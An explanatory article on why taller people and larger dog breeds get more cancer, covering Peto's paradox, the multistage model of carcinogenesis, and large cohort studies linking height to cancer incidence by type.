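# Cancer risk and body size in people and dog breeds

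## Why a larger body should get more cancer

Cancer begins when a single cell escapes the controls on its division and its descendants multiply and spread into other tissue. Any dividing cell could in principle be that cell, so a body with more cells should have a higher risk. This pattern holds within both humans and dogs. Nunney's *Size matters* (2018) puts the increase in human cancer risk at about 10% for every extra 10 cm of height. Among modern European dog breeds, da Silva found in *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* (2026) that cancer causes about 17% of deaths at a body weight of 10 kg and about 29% at 50 kg.

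The pattern nearly disappears between species. An elephant can weigh 4,800 kg, more than 200,000 times as much as a mouse. If each of its cells were as likely to turn cancerous as a mouse's, almost every elephant would get cancer. Yet *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* (Lynch, 2025) gives a figure of about 4.5% for both elephants and the rock hyrax, a relative that weighs under 4 kg. Large, long-lived species do not get the vastly greater amount of cancer expected from their cell numbers and lifespans. Biologists call this Peto's paradox, after the British epidemiologist Richard Peto.

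### How a cell turns cancerous

Cells carry genes that limit their division. A driver mutation is a genetic change in a cell that moves it one step towards cancer. It may be a change in the DNA sequence, a rearranged chromosome, or an epigenetic change, meaning one that alters which genes are active without changing the sequence. Disabling a tumour suppressor gene usually takes two driver mutations, because a cell has two copies of each gene and one working copy is enough. A change to a single copy of a proto-oncogene, a gene that promotes growth, can move a cell towards cancer.

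A cell normally needs several of these changes to become cancerous. In the simplest case that Nunney describes, a tissue starts out in the embryo with no driver mutations. As its cells divide, a few pick one up and pass it to their descendants, some of which pick up another. Eventually, by bad luck, one cell holds a complete set and a cancer starts. This is called the multistage model. Because the full set has to be in one cell, a tissue can carry many driver mutations scattered among different cells and stay healthy.

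The model grew out of statistics on age. If a cancer requires M driver mutations, the rate of new cases should rise roughly as age to the power M − 1. In the 1950s, researchers found that the rates of several common cancers rose with about the fifth or sixth power of age, which suggests six or seven mutations (Nunney, *The real war on cancer*, 2012). Later estimates vary by cancer. According to Nunney’s *Resolving Peto’s paradox* (2020), retinoblastoma, a childhood eye cancer, needs only two driver mutations, while some cancers may need ten or more. Nunney also cites a conservative average of about four.

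### The formula

For a tissue that has finished growing, the model reduces to one line:

p ≈ C(ukT)^M

- p is the probability of getting a particular cancer over a lifetime.
- C is the number of cells at risk, usually the stem cells that renew the tissue.
- u is the chance of a given driver mutation at each cell division.
- k is the number of times each cell divides per year.
- T is the lifespan in years.
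- M is the number of driver mutations that one cell needs.

Over a lifetime, a single line of cells divides kT times. Each division carries a chance u of a particular driver mutation, so the chance of having that mutation by the end is about ukT. The chance of having all M driver mutations is about (ukT)^M. If the tissue has C such lines, the total risk is about C times as large, or C(ukT)^M.

With invented round numbers of 100 million cells, a mutation chance of one in a million, 50 divisions a year, 60 years of life and M = 4, ukT is 0.003 and p is about 0.8%. Doubling the number of cells doubles the risk to 1.6%. Doubling the lifespan multiplies it by 2^4, or 16, to about 13%. Doubling the division rate has the same effect, since the formula multiplies k by T. Having 10% more cells raises the risk by 10%, while cells that divide 10% faster raise it by 46%. Anything that speeds up cell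 division in tall people could therefore raise their risk much more than their extra cells do.

The formula is an approximation for rare cancers. C(ukT)^M can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability, and even when it gives 13%, the exact version of the model gives about 12%. The formula also assumes that every driver mutation occurs at the same rate and that all the genes involved are tumour suppressors. Nunney reports that relaxing such assumptions changes little. More importantly, the formula ignores that a cell with only some of the driver mutations may multiply into a small clump before the next mutation occurs. A clump of 100 cells makes each later step 100 times as likely, and modellers usually allow for this by raising u.

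Under the formula, a body with twice as many cells has twice the cancer risk only if both bodies' cells mutate at the same rate, and both bodies renew their tissues at the same pace, live equally long and have equally good cancer suppression. Cancer suppression means the inherited mechanisms that stop cells becoming cancerous or remove them when they do. These further assumptions are a reasonable starting point for comparing two people, but are badly wrong for comparing a person with a mouse.

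### Peto's comparison of people and mice

According to Tollis, Boddy and Maley's *Peto's Paradox* (2017), Peto came to the question from experiments on mice, in which the chance of a tumour depended on how long the animals had been exposed to the carcinogen benzpyrene. In a 1977 book chapter, he compared species. A person has about 1,000 times as many cells as a mouse and lives at least 30 times as long, yet the two get carcinomas, the cancers of linings and surfaces such as the gut and skin, at rates that are not vastly different. Peto asked whether human stem cells were really "1 billion or 1 trillion times more 'cancer proof'" than those of a mouse.

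The formula reproduces both of those numbers. Having 1,000 times as many cells multiplies the risk by 1,000. Living 30 times as long multiplies it by 30^M, which is 810,000 if M is 4 and 729 million if M is 6. Together, they multiply the risk by roughly a billion if M is 4 or a trillion if M is 6. Most of the excess comes from the longer life rather than the larger body, which is easy to miss because people usually describe the paradox in terms of size.

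Nunney ran a similar comparison for cancers of the bowel, liver and oesophagus. The calculation began with a mouse that had a 1% lifetime risk of each cancer, then increased its weight to 60 kg and its lifespan to 80 years, with nothing else changed. The risk of each cancer rose to 100%.

*Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale* (Simons, 2025) illustrates how steeply cancer risk should rise with cell number, using a one in a million chance that any given cell turns cancerous. An animal of 10,000 cells then has a 1% risk, and by about three million cells nearly every animal gets cancer. Real mammals have far more cells than that. Some recent surveys report that risk rises by a few percentage points from the smallest species to the largest, but resolving the paradox would take a rise roughly as large as the predicted one.

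### The evolutionary answer

Peto presumed that some by-product of our evolved ability to grow big and live long kept cancers down. But a by-product would have to happen to offset the added risk by about the right amount in one species after another. Natural selection could explain the match. *Lineage selection and the evolution of multistage carcinogenesis* (Nunney, 1999) presented a formal model of this idea.

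If a species grows larger over many generations, more of its members die of cancer before they have finished breeding. Inherited variants that make cancer rarer then spread, because their carriers leave more descendants, and the cancer rate falls again. It stops falling once cancer reduces the number of offspring too little for natural selection to have much effect. Cancers of old age persist for the same reason, since the animal has already bred by the time they appear.

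The same arithmetic that makes the paradox look so large also means that fairly small changes could resolve it. In the invented example above, one extra tumour suppressor gene would add two driver mutations to the set and cut the risk about 110,000-fold. Lowering the mutation rate also has a large effect, because the formula raises that rate to the power M. Whales have about 1,000 times as many cells as people, and *Solutions to Peto's paradox revealed by mathematical modelling* (Caulin, Graham and colleagues, 2015) estimates that a two- to three-fold drop in the mutation rate would compensate for this.

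The difference between mice and people is harder to explain because people also live much longer. For bowel cancer, Nunney found that a lower mutation rate alone would be enough only if the rate per division fell 578-fold, far more than anyone has observed, and concluded that extra genetic controls were more likely. Lower mutation rates do seem to help. *From mice to humans* describes a comparison of bowel tissue from 16 mammal species in which long-lived animals gained far fewer mutations a year and so had about the same total at the end of life as short-lived ones. If that holds for other tissues, lower mutation rates offset the difference in lifespan, and other defences must offset the difference in cell number.

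Researchers can observe some of those defences in the laboratory. Nunney reports that disrupting two control pathways can make mouse connective-tissue cells divide indefinitely, whereas four more pathways are involved in human cells. Small rodents keep telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the ends of chromosomes and lets cells go on dividing, active in their body tissues. Capybaras and beavers, the largest rodents, almost completely shut it down. They are only distantly related, so they must have evolved this shutdown separately.

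A rival explanation is that large animals need no new defences against cancer because they burn less energy per cell, so their cells may divide or mutate more slowly. Nunney tested this with the usual relationship between weight and metabolism, and the calculated human risk still reached 100%. The explanation also fails within species. Metabolism slows with size there too, and for cancers that need four or more driver mutations, the slowdown should more than cancel the effect of the extra cells. Tall people and large dogs would then get less cancer than short people and small dogs, but they get more.

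### Measuring cancer

Incidence is the rate at which new cancers appear, usually per 1,000 or 100,000 people per year. Mortality is the rate at which people die of cancer, so it depends on treatment as well as incidence. A hazard ratio compares the rate of cancer in two groups at the same age. The hazard ratio per 10 cm is the factor by which that rate changes for each extra 10 cm of height. A value of 1.10 means that, at any given age, the rate is 10% higher for someone 10 cm taller and 21% higher for someone 20 cm taller.

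*Adult height in relation to risk of cancer* is a study of 22.8 million Korean adults. The shortest fifth had 5.80 new cancers per 1,000 people per year and the tallest fifth had 7.01, which is 1.21 times as many. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, smoking and several other factors, the hazard ratio was 1.28. The adjusted ratio is higher probably because younger Koreans tend to be taller and young people get less cancer, so the raw rates understate the effect of height.

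Dog studies often use the cancer share of deaths instead, which is the proportion of deaths in a breed that are due to cancer. The 17% and 29% at the start of this section are such shares, although da Silva calls them cancer mortality rates. A share can rise because cancer becomes more common or because other causes of death become rarer, and it is not the risk of cancer at a given age.

### People, breeds and species

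Most confusion about size and cancer comes from mixing up comparisons between individuals in one population, between breeds of one species, and between species.

Individuals in one population share a gene pool. Tall people have children with short people, so selection cannot give the tall a separate, better set of defences, and on average both have the same cancer suppression. The main difference is the number of cells, because mammals grow bigger chiefly by making more cells. The multistage model therefore predicts that larger individuals within a population get more cancer. Nunney allows for exceptions, such as gene variants that both add height and protect against cancer, but considers such variants unlikely on current evidence.

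Dog breeds belong to one species, but breeders keep their gene pools largely separate and have made their typical weights differ more than 25-fold. Cancer suppression could in principle have changed along with size, though researchers dispute whether large breeds have had enough time for this. Large dogs also die younger, which lowers their lifetime risk. Nunney compared a 60 kg dog that lives 9 years with a 35 kg dog that lives 11. With M = 3, the extra weight multiplies the lifetime risk by 1.71 and the shorter life multiplies it by 0.55, so the larger dog's lifetime risk is 0.94 times that of the smaller dog. At any given age, its risk would still be 71% higher.

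Species have had separate gene pools for far longer than dog breeds have, often for millions of years, so every term in the formula can differ between, for example, a mouse and an elephant. As Dujon, Biro and colleagues note in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (2025), the model works well for people and for dogs, but the trends it predicts are weak or absent across species. Both findings can be true because extra cells add risk wherever cancer suppression stays the same, and suppression has had time to change between species.

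## Studies that followed people of different heights

Epidemiologists use cohort studies to test whether taller people get more cancer. They record the heights of a large group of adults without cancer, follow them for years and compare how often people of different heights develop the disease.

In the newest large cohort study, *Body height and the excess cancer risk in men* (2025), Radkiewicz, Edgren and colleagues followed 6.16 million people in Sweden. They took heights from conscription, maternity and passport records and linked them to the national cancer register for 1960 to 2011. They counted 285,778 cancers of 39 types and subtypes. After they allowed for year of birth and education, taller people had clearly higher rates of 27 of these types, mostly by 10% to 30% for each extra 10 cm. Only stomach cancer was clearly less common in taller people.

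Radkiewicz and colleagues left out breast, prostate and other cancers that mainly or only affect one sex, so they have no figure for cancer as a whole. Benyi, Linder and colleagues (2019) give one in *Adult height is associated with risk of cancer and mortality*, based on 5.5 million Swedes. The hazard ratio for any cancer per 10 cm of height was 1.19 in women and 1.11 in men. Both teams used the Swedish passport register, so many of the same people are probably in both studies, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

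### The main cohorts

The best-documented cohort is the Million Women Study. Between 1996 and 2001, 1.3 million middle-aged British women invited to breast screening filled in a questionnaire about their height, health and habits. Over about the next nine years, 97,376 of them developed cancer. In *Height and cancer incidence in the Million Women Study*, Green, Cairns and colleagues (2011) found that the cancer rate was 16% higher for every extra 10 cm of height (hazard ratio 1.16). The tallest group, which averaged 174 cm, had a 37% higher rate than the shortest, which averaged 153 cm. The researchers adjusted for region, deprivation, smoking, alcohol, body-mass index, exercise, age at first period, number of children and age at first birth. Family doctors also measured 3,762 of the women, and the results agreed well with the heights they had reported.

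Green and colleagues then pooled their result with ten earlier studies from Europe, North America, Asia and Australasia. The relative risk of cancer for each extra 10 cm of height was 1.15 for women and 1.10 for men. The results were very similar across populations, though their average heights ranged from 155 to 179 cm.

*Pooled cohort study on height and risk of cancer and cancer death* (Wirén, Häggström and colleagues, 2013) combined seven cohorts from Norway, Sweden and Austria. Staff at health examinations had measured everyone's height, which avoids the errors of self-reporting. The main analysis adjusted for age and date of birth, but the researchers had no data on wealth or childbearing. *Attained height, sex, and risk of cancer at different anatomic sites* (Kabat, Kim and colleagues, 2014) used self-reported heights from a US diet and health study that the National Institutes of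 Health ran with AARP, an organisation for older Americans.

The largest cohort is Korean. For *Adult height in relation to risk of cancer*, Yoon Jin Choi and colleagues used records of health check-ups. The published recruitment figures are 17.4 million people at the start, about 23 million subtracted and 22.8 million at the end, so at least one must be a misprint. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, body-mass index, smoking, alcohol, exercise and diabetes.

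| Study | Country | People | Cancers | Follow-up | Women, per 10 cm | Men, per 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benyi and colleagues | Sweden | 5.5 million | 278,299 | up to 54 years | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| Choi and colleagues | South Korea | 22.8 million | 765,651 | about 5 years | 1.23 | 1.10 |
| Green and colleagues | United Kingdom | 1.3 million | 97,376 | 9.4 years (median) | 1.16 | – |
| Wirén and colleagues | Norway, Sweden, Austria | 585,928 | 38,862 | 12.7 years (mean) | 1.14 | 1.08 |
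| Kabat and colleagues | United States | 481,197 | 74,546 | 10.5 years (median) | 1.08 | 1.05 |

The Korean and pooled European studies give hazard ratios per 5 cm of height. The table shows the squares of these ratios, which are the hazard ratios per 10 cm, because each 5 cm step multiplies the rate by the same ratio.

The American figures are the lowest, for reasons that aren't clear. Errors in self-reported height would make the effect look smaller, but most of the heights in the study by Benyi and colleagues were self-reported too. Even the American estimates are clearly above 1. In *A growing link*, Giovannucci (2019) calls the association "remarkably robust" and notes that it is fairly linear, so each extra 10 cm adds about as much risk as the last.

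Height also has a larger effect on cancer risk in women than in men in all four cohorts that included both. Smoking may account for some of this difference, since more men smoke and height has a weaker effect on cancer in smokers. It can't explain all of it, because Choi and colleagues found that the difference generally remained when they compared men and women within each group, smokers and non-smokers.

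### Results by type of cancer

Green and colleagues examined 17 types of cancer in the Million Women Study. The rate rose with height for 15 of them, and the rise was statistically significant for ten. The rates of melanoma, kidney cancer and leukaemia rose most. The table below compares these results with those from Sweden and Korea. The British and Swedish columns give the hazard ratio per 10 cm. The Korean column compares the tallest fifth with the shortest fifth, who were about 15 cm apart, so the same effect produces a larger number in that column.

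| Cancer | British women (Green and colleagues) | Sweden (Radkiewicz and colleagues) | Korea, tallest against shortest fifth (Choi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 1.32 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Kidney | 1.29 | 1.23 | 1.56 |
| Leukaemia | 1.26 | 1.04 to 1.27, by type | 1.34 |
| Colon | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.26 (with rectum) |
| Brain and nervous system | 1.20 | 1.19 (brain) | 1.24 |
| Breast | 1.17 | – | 1.45 |
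| Ovary | 1.17 | – | 1.27 |
| Rectum | 1.14 | 1.10 | (with colon) |
| Lung | no clear link | 1.09 | 1.31 |
| Pancreas | no clear link | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| Cervix | – | – | 1.09 |
| Oesophagus | no clear link | 1.04 and 1.06, by type | 1.08 |
| Mouth and throat | 0.94, not significant | 0.91 to 1.10, by site (salivary glands 1.25) | 1.09 |
| Stomach | no clear link | 0.94 | 1.11 |

Reviews of single cancers give similar numbers. The meta-analysis *Anthropometrics, cancer risks, and survival outcomes in adult patients with glioma* combines eight studies of glioma, a type of brain tumour, and gives a hazard ratio of 1.19 per 10 cm of height. For bowel cancer, Physician's Weekly (2022) reports a pooled figure of 1.14 from 19 studies.

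Melanoma has the strongest or nearly the strongest association with height of any cancer in most Western cohorts. Tall people have more skin and perhaps more moles, and they may spend more time in the sun. Wirén and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 2,083 women with melanoma in which adjusting for sun exposure and physical appearance did not change the effect of height, which counts against sun exposure as the explanation.

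The link between height and breast cancer is less consistent than the table suggests. Wirén and colleagues found an 11% higher rate per 5 cm of height in women over 60 and no increase in women under 50. In *Height and birthweight and the risk of cancer* (2018), the World Cancer Research Fund's expert panel reviewed the wider evidence and judged the link convincing for breast cancer both before and after the menopause, and for bowel and ovarian cancer. It judged the link probable for cancers of the pancreas, womb lining, prostate and kidney, and for melanoma.

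In earlier studies, height seemed to make no difference to the risk of pancreatic cancer, probably because the cancer is fairly rare and the studies had too few cases to detect a link. The Swedish and Korean studies found a modest increase in risk with height. Stomach, oesophageal and most mouth and throat cancers still show little or no link. Cervical cancer shows a weak link in Korea, where the risk was 9% higher in the tallest fifth than in the shortest, compared with 28% higher for all cancers.

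### Why smoking hides part of the effect

Smoking causes many of the cancers that are weakly linked to height. If shorter people smoke more, their extra risk from smoking could offset the extra risk that comes with being tall.

The Million Women Study was large enough to analyse women who had never smoked separately. Among them, the risk of smoking-related cancers rose by 17% for every 10 cm of height, about as much as the risk of other cancers. Among current smokers, it rose by only 5%, while the risk of other cancers rose about as much as in women who had never smoked. The smoking-related cancers included bowel cancer, which smoking affects only weakly. When Green and colleagues excluded it, the increases fell to 10% in women who had never smoked and 2% in current smokers, and the difference between the two groups was only borderline statistically significant.

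Among people who don't smoke, taller people do get more of these cancers. But if the effect looked weaker overall only because short people are more likely to smoke, comparing smokers with other smokers should have restored it in full, and it didn't.

An extra 10 cm of height went with a 5% higher rate of smoking-related cancers in women who smoked and a 17% higher rate in women who had never smoked. The percentage is smaller in smokers partly because they have many more of these cancers to begin with. The cancers appeared in 599 of every 100,000 smokers per year, against 176 of every 100,000 women who had never smoked, so both increases amount to about 30 more cases per 100,000 women a year.

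This is still a puzzle for the multistage model. If tobacco smoke raises the chance of a driver mutation in every exposed cell, it should multiply the risk of tall and short people by the same factor, leaving the ratio between them unchanged. One possible explanation is that short smokers smoke more heavily than tall ones. Green and colleagues divided current smokers only into those on fewer than 15 cigarettes a day and those on 15 or more, so smoking could still differ widely within each group.

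Lung cancer seems to follow the same pattern as other cancers, though smoking may hide some of the effect of height. In Sweden, Radkiewicz and colleagues had no smoking data for most people, and found that the lung cancer rate rose by 17% per 10 cm of height in women but only 4% in men. They suggest that smoking hides more of the effect in men because it is more closely tied to social class in Swedish men than in Swedish women. Researchers in Korea, who adjusted for smoking, found 31% more lung cancer in the tallest fifth of people than in the shortest, slightly above the increase for all cancers.

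Oesophageal cancer might be an exception to the link between height and cancer risk. The Korean study adjusted for smoking and alcohol and still found no steady rise in risk from one height group to the next.

### Why infection may explain stomach cancer

The main cause of stomach cancer is *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that people usually catch in childhood. Infected children tend to grow less well, so the same infection could make a person shorter and, decades later, give them cancer. Stomach cancer could then be more common in short people even if being tall itself raised the risk.

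Wirén and colleagues propose this to explain their result, in which stomach cancer in men fell by 8% for every extra 5 cm of height. The Korean evidence also fits. Sung and colleagues, in a 2009 cohort study with about 33,000 cancers, found higher rates of colon, breast and ovarian cancer in taller women, but no clear link with stomach cancer. Choi and colleagues later studied a younger generation and found a small increase. The share of Koreans with the bacterium fell from 67% to 54% between 1998 and 2011, so infection would have been less likely to mask an effect of height. However, the later study was also far larger and could detect a smaller effect. The meta-analysis *Adult height is not associated with the risk of stomach cancer* found no significant trend overall, and its one significant increase in a subgroup comes almost entirely from Choi and colleagues' data.

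The infection explanation is plausible, but these cohorts can't confirm it because the researchers didn't test participants for the bacterium. A proper test would compare tall and short people who had never been infected.

Infection can also produce a false link between height and cancer. In the 2009 Korean cohort, taller people had more liver cancer, but the link shrank markedly once Sung and colleagues adjusted for hepatitis B.

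Infection does not always remove the effect of height, either. Human papillomavirus causes most anal cancers and nearly all cervical cancers. People usually catch it through sex, too late for it to stunt their growth. Radkiewicz and colleagues found that the risk of anal cancer rose by 22% per 10 cm of height, more than for most cancers in their study. The weak result for cervical cancer therefore needs another explanation. One possibility is that taller women attend screening more often, so growths in the cervix are more often found and removed before they turn cancerous.

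### From relative to absolute risk

A hazard ratio of 1.1 is hard to interpret without a starting risk. Suppose that 40% of people of average height get cancer at some point in their lives, though the real figure varies with country and sex.

A hazard ratio of 1.1 raises a lifetime cancer risk of 40% to 43%. If 60% of people never get cancer at the original rate, then 0.6^1.1, or 57%, never get it at a rate 1.1 times as high. Multiplying 40% by 1.1 gives 44%, which is too high because the hazard ratio applies to the rate among people who haven't yet had cancer, and that group shrinks as more of them get it.

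| Height compared with average | Hazard ratio | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm shorter | 0.91 | 37% |
| Average | 1.00 | 40% |
| 10 cm taller | 1.10 | 43% |
| 20 cm taller | 1.21 | 46% |

Out of 100 people who are 10 cm taller than average, about three more get cancer than out of 100 people of average height. This estimate does not account for deaths from other causes. Some people die of something else before they would have got cancer, which makes the actual difference smaller. Tall people also die less often of other causes, which makes it larger again.

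The effect looks even smaller as a yearly rate. Women in the Million Women Study developed cancer at a rate of about 830 per 100,000 per year. A 16 per cent increase for each extra 10 cm of height adds about 130 cases, or one extra cancer a year for every 750 women who are 10 cm taller. In the Swedish data, melanoma risk rose most steeply with height, but the melanoma rate was only 26 per 100,000 per year, so an extra 10 cm added about eight cases per 100,000 per year.

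Europeans grew taller by about 1 cm per decade during the 20th century. Green and colleagues estimate that this could have made cancer incidence 10% to 15% higher than if heights had not changed, provided that the effect of height doesn't depend on other things that changed over the same period.

### Wealth, weight and screening

Tall people differ from short people in many ways besides height. In the Million Women Study, 26% of the shortest women lived in the most deprived fifth of areas, compared with 17% of the tallest. The tallest women were half as likely to be obese and somewhat less likely to smoke. They also drank more alcohol, had fewer children and had them later. Having children late or not at all raises the risk of breast cancer.

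Adjusting for all these differences together did not shrink the effect of height, as would be expected if they explained it. The hazard ratio per 10 cm rose from 1.14, adjusted only for age and region, to 1.16. Adjusting for the number of children lowered it slightly, to 1.13, but the other adjustments left it the same or raised it. The effect was also about the same in rich, middling and poor women.

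The relationship between height and habits also differs between countries. Tall British women smoked less than short ones, while tall Koreans smoked slightly more. In the pooled European cohorts, tall women smoked more and tall men smoked less. Cancer rose with height in all of these groups, even though a lifestyle factor that made tall people look more prone to cancer in one group would often make them look less prone in another.

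Body weight doesn't explain the effect of height either. Tall people weigh more, but they are less likely to be obese, and obesity raises the risk of several cancers. However, Wirén and colleagues found that height had a stronger effect in overweight men (6% per 5 cm) than in men of normal weight or below (2%), but found no such difference in women.

Screening could produce a false link between height and cancer if taller people, who tend to be better off, were tested more and so diagnosed more often. The Women's Health Initiative, an American study of postmenopausal women, had records of mammograms, cervical smears and bowel screening. The rate of cancer rose by 13% per 10 cm of height, according to The ASCO Post, and Medical Xpress (2013) reports that the results didn't change when the researchers accounted for screening history. Screening is more likely to have affected the results for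 thyroid cancer in South Korea, where doctors using ultrasound have found very many small thyroid tumours that might never have caused harm. Thyroid cancer had one of the largest increases with height of any cancer there. But the rate of the most common forms of thyroid cancer also rose by 20% per 10 cm in Sweden.

Childhood conditions are much harder to account for, because most cohorts begin in middle age and a woman's income at 55 is a poor guide to what she ate or which infections she had as a child. Wirén and colleagues looked separately at Austrians and Norwegians born before the end of 1945, whose diets the war may have restricted, and found no difference in the effect of height. This result is somewhat reassuring, though the test was crude.

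### New cases, deaths and heart disease

Taller people also die of cancer more often, which suggests that their extra cases are not simply harmless tumours that doctors are more likely to find. The increase in deaths is smaller than the increase in new cases. Benyi and colleagues found that cancer deaths rose by 15% per 10 cm of height in women and 5% in men, compared with 19% and 11% for new cases. Wirén and colleagues found that deaths rose by about 6% per 10 cm in both sexes.

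Extra diagnoses and better treatment for wealthier people may account for some of the gap. The mix of cancers probably matters as well. Melanoma and thyroid cancer rise steeply with height, and most patients survive them. Stomach and oesophageal cancers, which are much more often fatal, barely rise or even fall. When a dangerous cancer does become more common with height, deaths from it can rise sharply too. Among men in the pooled European cohorts, deaths from the main type of kidney cancer rose by 18% for every extra 5 cm of height.

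Despite this, tall people don't die younger. In Sweden, the overall death rate was 2% lower in women and 9% lower in men for each additional 10 cm of height, because short people died more often of heart disease and several other causes. The World Cancer Research Fund panel also lists lower death rates from stroke, heart failure and diabetes among tall people.

Fewer deaths from heart disease can't explain the higher cancer rates among tall people in these cohorts, because hazard ratios compare people who are still alive at the same age. Having fewer deaths from heart disease would, however, raise tall people's lifetime risk of cancer, and it does distort the share of their deaths due to cancer. Among Swedish men, an extra 10 cm of height was associated with a 5% higher death rate from cancer and a 9% lower death rate overall. The share of deaths due to cancer therefore rose by about 15%,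 three times as much as the cancer death rate.

### Height as a marker

Researchers can't assign people to be tall, so a cohort study can't show directly that height causes cancer. The World Cancer Research Fund panel thinks height itself is unlikely to affect the risk. It treats height as a marker of the genes, hormones and nutrition that shape growth between conception and adulthood, and says some of these raise the risk.

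Radkiewicz and colleagues instead treated height as a stand-in for the number of stem cells, and used it to study why men get more cancer than women. Swedish men averaged 179 cm and women 165 cm. Men had an 18% higher rate of colon cancer than women before adjustment for height, and a 5% lower rate after it. For kidney cancer, height accounted for about 41% of the difference between the sexes.

These results do not show that the number of cells is responsible. If colon cancer risk rises by 18% per 10 cm, a 14 cm gap would produce a difference of about 26%, more than the excess in men. The calculation would be the same if height were a proxy for a growth hormone, childhood diet or anything else that varies with it. Radkiewicz and colleagues argue that no known risk factor explains the pattern better than cell number, but they did not measure the number of cells in the people they studied.

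The main alternative explanation to cell number is growth signalling. Green and colleagues point to insulin-like growth factor I (IGF-I), a hormone that promotes growth and cell division. Children with more of it tend to grow taller, and adults with more of it have higher rates of some cancers. People with gene variants for greater height also get more cancer, as *Body size and composition and risk of site-specific cancers* reports, which makes it less likely that wealth or upbringing explains the whole link between height and cancer. But people who inherit these variants may have both more cells and stronger growth signals, so data on adult height can't separate the two effects.

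## Whether cell numbers predict the size of the height effect

The cell-number hypothesis predicts how much more cancer taller people should get. In *Size matters*, Nunney calculated the increase that extra cells alone should cause and compared it with the results of large cohort studies.

### The calculation

In the multistage model, the risk of a particular cancer by age T is about C(ukT)^M, where C is the number of cells at risk. The derivative with respect to T, MC(uk)^M × T^(M−1), is the rate of new cases at that age. If a tall and a short person of the same age differ only in C, the hazard ratio is the tall person's C divided by the short person's.

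The risk of a cancer that needs two driver mutations should therefore rise with height as much as the risk of one that needs ten, if the two tissues gain cells with height at the same rate.

Nobody has counted the cells of thousands of people of different heights, so Nunney used fat-free body mass as a stand-in. If it grows as height to the power b, and h is the average height in centimetres, then:

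hazard ratio per 10 cm = [(h + 5)/(h − 5)]^b

Tall people are slimmer for their height than short people, so b is less than 3, the value it would have if both had the same proportions. The body-mass index, which divides weight by the square of height, assumes that b is 2, and published measurements of fat-free mass give 2.05 for women and 1.86 for men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Average height (h) | 162 cm | 175 cm |
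| Exponent (b) | 2.05 | 1.86 |
| Calculation | (167/157)^2.05 | (180/170)^1.86 |
| Predicted hazard ratio per 10 cm | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| Observed hazard ratio per 10 cm | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| Prediction if b is anywhere from 1 to 3 | 1.06 to 1.20 | 1.06 to 1.19 |

The observed figures are weighted averages from the British, American and pooled European cohorts and an earlier Korean one. The British cohort contributed only to the figure for women. Nunney also looked at 23 categories of cancer separately. Risk rose significantly with height in 18 of them and fell significantly in none.

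The formula also gives a slightly larger effect in women than in men, as the cohorts do. This is partly because 10 cm is a bigger share of a shorter person's height.

### How demanding the prediction is

The predictions are within two percentage points of the averages, but the individual cohorts vary much more. Among women, the hazard ratio per 10 cm was 1.08 in the American cohort and 1.16 in the British one. Two larger studies that weren't part of the test gave 1.19 for Swedish women and 1.23 for Korean women. Shorter average height can't explain the Korean figure, since the formula gives only 1.14 for women who average 155 cm. The same studies gave 1.11 for Swedish men and 1.10 for Korean men, very close to the prediction. The gap between the sexes was therefore eight points in the Swedish study and thirteen in the Korean one, while the formula predicts two.

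The five categories that didn't rise significantly with height were cancers of the pancreas, oesophagus, stomach, mouth and throat, and cervix. Smoking and infection may be hiding part of the effect of height on these cancers, which are included in the overall averages of 1.12 and 1.09. If so, the true averages are higher, and the match with the prediction may be partly luck.

The prediction is also much less precise for single cancers. Brain size rises roughly in line with height (b = 1), while spleen size rises roughly with the cube of height (b = 3), so a hazard ratio anywhere from about 1.06 to 1.20 per 10 cm would fit. Of the 39 types and subtypes of cancer in the later Swedish results from Radkiewicz and colleagues, 20 have hazard ratios in this range, ten fall below it and nine above. Eight of the ten low ones are cancers of the mouth, throat, oesophagus, stomach, liver or lung, for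 which smoking, alcohol or infection are often major causes. Of the nine high ones, only melanoma and other skin cancers exceed 1.20 by more than the statistical uncertainty. These results fit the cell-number hypothesis fairly well, but they would fit any other cause that added 6% to 20% to the risk per 10 cm equally well.

Faster cell division is one such cause. Suppose tall people had no extra cells at risk, but their cells divided 3% faster for every 10 cm of height. For a cancer with four driver mutations, the hazard ratio would be 1.03^4, or 1.13, the same figure that cell number predicts for women. The agreement therefore shows that extra cells could be enough to explain the height effect, but not that they cause it. Nunney points out that most rival explanations make no numerical prediction, which makes them harder to test but doesn't make them wrong.

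The two effects can't both operate at full strength in most tissues, though, because together they would give a hazard ratio of about 1.27, higher than any of these cohorts found for cancer as a whole. If risk rises in proportion to the number of cells, a general increase in the rate of cell division can add little to it.

In *The real war on cancer*, Nunney had already tried the calculation in reverse, using relative risks per 10 cm of 1.14 for women and 1.10 for men to work out people's average height. With b = 2, the results were 147 cm for women and 204 cm for men, which is clearly wrong. With b = 2.17 for women and 1.78 for men, values taken from a study of body composition, the results were a reasonable 161 cm and 182 cm.

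The data are too imprecise for the implied heights, whether absurd or sensible, to be good evidence about the hypothesis. For men of 175 cm, b = 2 predicts a hazard ratio of 1.12 rather than 1.10. That difference is well within the spread between cohorts, but calculating height from the hazard ratio turns it into an error of almost 30 cm. The later test has the same problem. Its observed ratios of 1.12 and 1.09, with the exponents in the table, imply average heights of about 180 cm for women and 215 cm for men.

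### Melanoma and thyroid cancer

Melanoma departs most clearly from the prediction. Skin area grows with roughly the 1.5th power of height, so the extra skin cells in taller people should give a hazard ratio of about 1.09, but the pooled figure for both sexes is 1.24. The risk of other skin cancers also rises more steeply with height than predicted, so the discrepancy probably isn't specific to melanoma.

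Nunney's proposed explanation is that skin cells divide slightly faster in tall people. If division rates differ as well as cell numbers, the formula becomes:

hazard ratio = (ratio of cell numbers) × (ratio of division rates)^M

Dividing 1.24 by 1.09 leaves a factor of 1.14 to explain. If melanoma needs four driver mutations, the division rate must rise by a factor of the fourth root of 1.14, or about 3.3% per 10 cm. If it needs six, 2.2% is enough. Because cancer risk scales with the division rate raised to the power M, the number of driver mutations, a difference in division rate that would be very hard to measure produces a large difference in cancer risk.

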